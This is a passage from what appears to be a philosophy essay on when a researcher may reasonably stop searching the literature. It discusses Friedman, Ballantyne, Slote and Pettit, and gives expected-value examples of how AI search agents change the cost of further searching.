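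Friedman sets out the conflict with two principles. The first is that if you want to figure out the answer to a question, you ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out, which here means concentrating on the windows. The second, which seems almost too obvious to state, is that you are permitted to believe something if you have excellent evidence for it. But forming all the other beliefs your evidence supports would ruin the count, so the first principle forbids something the second allows. If people are required to believe whatever their evidence supports, as some philosophers think, the conflict is worse, because nobody can meet both requirements at once.

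Friedman prefers to treat the norms of belief and the norms of inquiry as a single set, which means giving up some familiar principles about belief. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, replies that norms of inquiry are practical, so they don't belong with the norms of belief. Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, tries to keep both kinds of norm.

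A researcher with a search agent is much like the person counting windows. The agent can keep supplying true and interesting papers for as long as it runs, and reading them all would prevent the researcher from answering their original question. Friedman's first principle gives the researcher a reason to ignore most of these papers, but it can also require a wider search. Someone who wants to know whether any field has already tried a method can't find out by reading only their own field's journals.

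### Knowing how much one has not read

A researcher who stops usually knows that a great deal remains unread. Nathan Ballantyne argued in *The Significance of Unpossessed Evidence* (2015) that this knowledge can itself be a reason for doubt. His argument uses the idea of a defeater, which is something that makes it unreasonable to go on holding a belief, such as a good objection or a sign that the evidence was unreliable. One version goes roughly as follows:

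1. If a person has reason to think they have very likely missed a defeater for a belief, that is itself a defeater, unless they have an answer to it.
2. This person has reason to think they have very likely missed one.
3. They have no answer to it.
4. So they have an unanswered defeater for the belief.

A long list of unread papers isn't enough to support the second premise. Most people have read almost none of the research on penicillin, but that gives them no reason to doubt that it kills bacteria. A researcher can similarly reply that the unread papers probably resemble the ones they have read, so if the first 60 contained no serious objection, there is little reason to expect one in the next 60.

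This reply is good if the 60 were roughly a random sample. If one paper in 20 contained a serious objection, the chance of reading 60 at random without meeting one would be only about 5%. But even then, if 1,000 papers remain unread and just one in 100 contains a serious objection, ten unread papers contain one, and a single objection may be enough to refute the belief.

Ballantyne also argues against relying on samples that may be unfair, in the sense that some possible selections were more likely than others. Almost no reading list would count as fair by that standard, but it is a strange one to apply to reading. A dozen papers recommended by specialists on opposite sides would probably be a better guide to a debate than a dozen drawn at random, many of which would be mediocre. A reading list doesn't have to be random, but the researcher should choose it in a way that gives serious objections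 a good chance of appearing.

Searching with only one vocabulary can favor one point of view. In the lawsuit that Blair and Maron studied, someone who read every document containing "accident" would have seen mostly the critics' side, and would have been wrong to assume that the other documents were similar.

Relying on one ranking can have the same effect. If a search engine puts heavily cited papers first, and papers that criticize a popular method attract few citations, the first 60 results may contain none of these critical papers, however many exist. Reading the next 60 results is only a weak test of whether they exist, because those results come from the same ranking.

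Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a serious objection exists in one of 200 relevant papers, 120 of them in their own field and 80 in another. They read 60 papers from their own field and find no objection. If the objection was equally likely to be in any of the 200, the chance that it exists falls to about 15%. If only people in the other field would have noticed the problem, the chance stays at 20%, and would stay there even if the researcher read the other 60 papers in their own field.

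In a review of *Knowing Our Limits*, the 2019 book in which Ballantyne developed these ideas, Fantl disputes the third premise. Fantl compares an unanswered objection to a trick proof that 2 = 1. A person who can't find the mistake can still be sure there is one, because everything else they know counts against the conclusion. Similarly, someone's total evidence for a belief may be strong enough to outweigh objections they can't answer individually. This reasoning works well for arithmetic but less well for a researcher whose total evidence came from searches using one vocabulary, because any bias in the reading list also biases the total evidence.

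Ballantyne's argument is also more worrying when the researcher knows of a particular objection. Even unread, a published refutation by a competent critic is much stronger evidence of a problem than a large unread literature, which is weak evidence.

Lower confidence in a method is a reason to keep searching. In the earlier example, suppose that thinking about unread work lowers the researcher's confidence in the method from 80% to 70%. Adopting it is now worth only 1, and certainty would add 6 instead of 4. The search with a 10% chance of settling the matter is therefore worth 0.6 instead of 0.4.

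### Turning down something better

Simon defended satisficing as a sensible response to limited time and knowledge. In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote went further and argued that it can be rational to be moderate and turn down something better even when taking it has no downside. In one of his examples, a person at work in the afternoon could have a snack from a nearby refrigerator. They would enjoy it and aren't dieting or worried about spoiling their dinner, but they decline because they feel fine as they are.

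Philip Pettit argued that a person who thinks one option is better has a reason to choose it and no reason to choose the worse one. If they do have a reason, perhaps because they value moderation or dislike fuss, the option they turned down wasn't really better for them overall. Ben Bradley later objected to a moral version of satisficing because it would let people make things worse for no reason, as long as the result was good enough. A researcher following such a rule could replace a good questionnaire with a worse one simply because both were adequate.

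Pettit's objection is convincing when both options are known. If a search agent has already found a better-tested questionnaire that is just as easy to use, "the old one is good enough" is no reason to prefer the old one. Slote's example is also a poor model for research because the person who skips the snack gives up only their own pleasure, while a medical reviewer who settles for a less accurate estimate does so on behalf of patients.

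A researcher deciding whether to search again, by contrast, doesn't know that anything better exists. Under Good's assumptions, they still can't expect to do worse by looking if the search takes no time, effort or money. But they can't search again every time for that reason, because there is always another query to try. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of wine that keeps improving forever. Whenever its owner thinks of opening it, waiting another day would be better, yet an owner who always waits will never drink it. Similarly, if such a search always had some chance of improving the paper, a researcher who always searched again would never publish. No stopping point would be the best possible, so they have to stop at one that could be improved on.

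Friedman allows for this. She favors the view that people should take the best means to their ends, but her argument depends only on the weaker principle that they should take the necessary means.

### When searching is cheap but reading is not

Every real search has a cost, so people usually defend stopping early by saying that further searching isn't worth it. In the example of the new method, a search is worthwhile if four times its chance of settling the matter is more than its cost. If the cost is 1, the chance has to be above 25%. If the cost is 0.01, any chance above 1 in 400 is enough, so it could be worth querying almost any field that might have studied the problem.

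But the researcher still has to read what the search finds. Suppose finding papers and reading them each took half of the original effort of 1. If finding them now takes 0.01, the total falls only to 0.51, and the search still needs about a 13% chance of success to be worthwhile. The search with a 10% chance has an expected value of 0.4, so it still isn't worth doing.

A model that reads the results first can change this. Suppose it passes something on in 30% of searches, 10% when it has found evidence that settles the matter and 20% when it has made a mistake. The researcher then pays the reading cost of 0.5 less than a third of the time, and the average total is

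0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.16.

This is well below 0.4, so the search is worth doing. If the model missed half of the decisive evidence, the search would be worth 0.2 and cost about 0.135, still leaving a small gain. The gain disappears if the model returns too many irrelevant papers or the researcher can't judge what it finds.

Automated search therefore leaves lack of time to read 2,000 papers as good a reason for stopping as ever, but it makes the weeks needed to learn engineers' terms for a topic a much less convincing one, because a model can suggest the terms and try them in a few minutes. A researcher with an hour left will usually do better to try another field's vocabulary than to read further down a familiar list. Each new search in the example is worth 0.4 only if it adds a fresh 10% chance of settling the matter, and a reworded query may add almost none.

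Researchers have the strongest reason to search other fields first when they want to write that nobody has ever tried a method. If they can't spare the time, they can make a smaller claim. "We found no earlier use of this method in PubMed" requires no further searching, and it will still be true if a 1985 engineering paper outside PubMed used the method.
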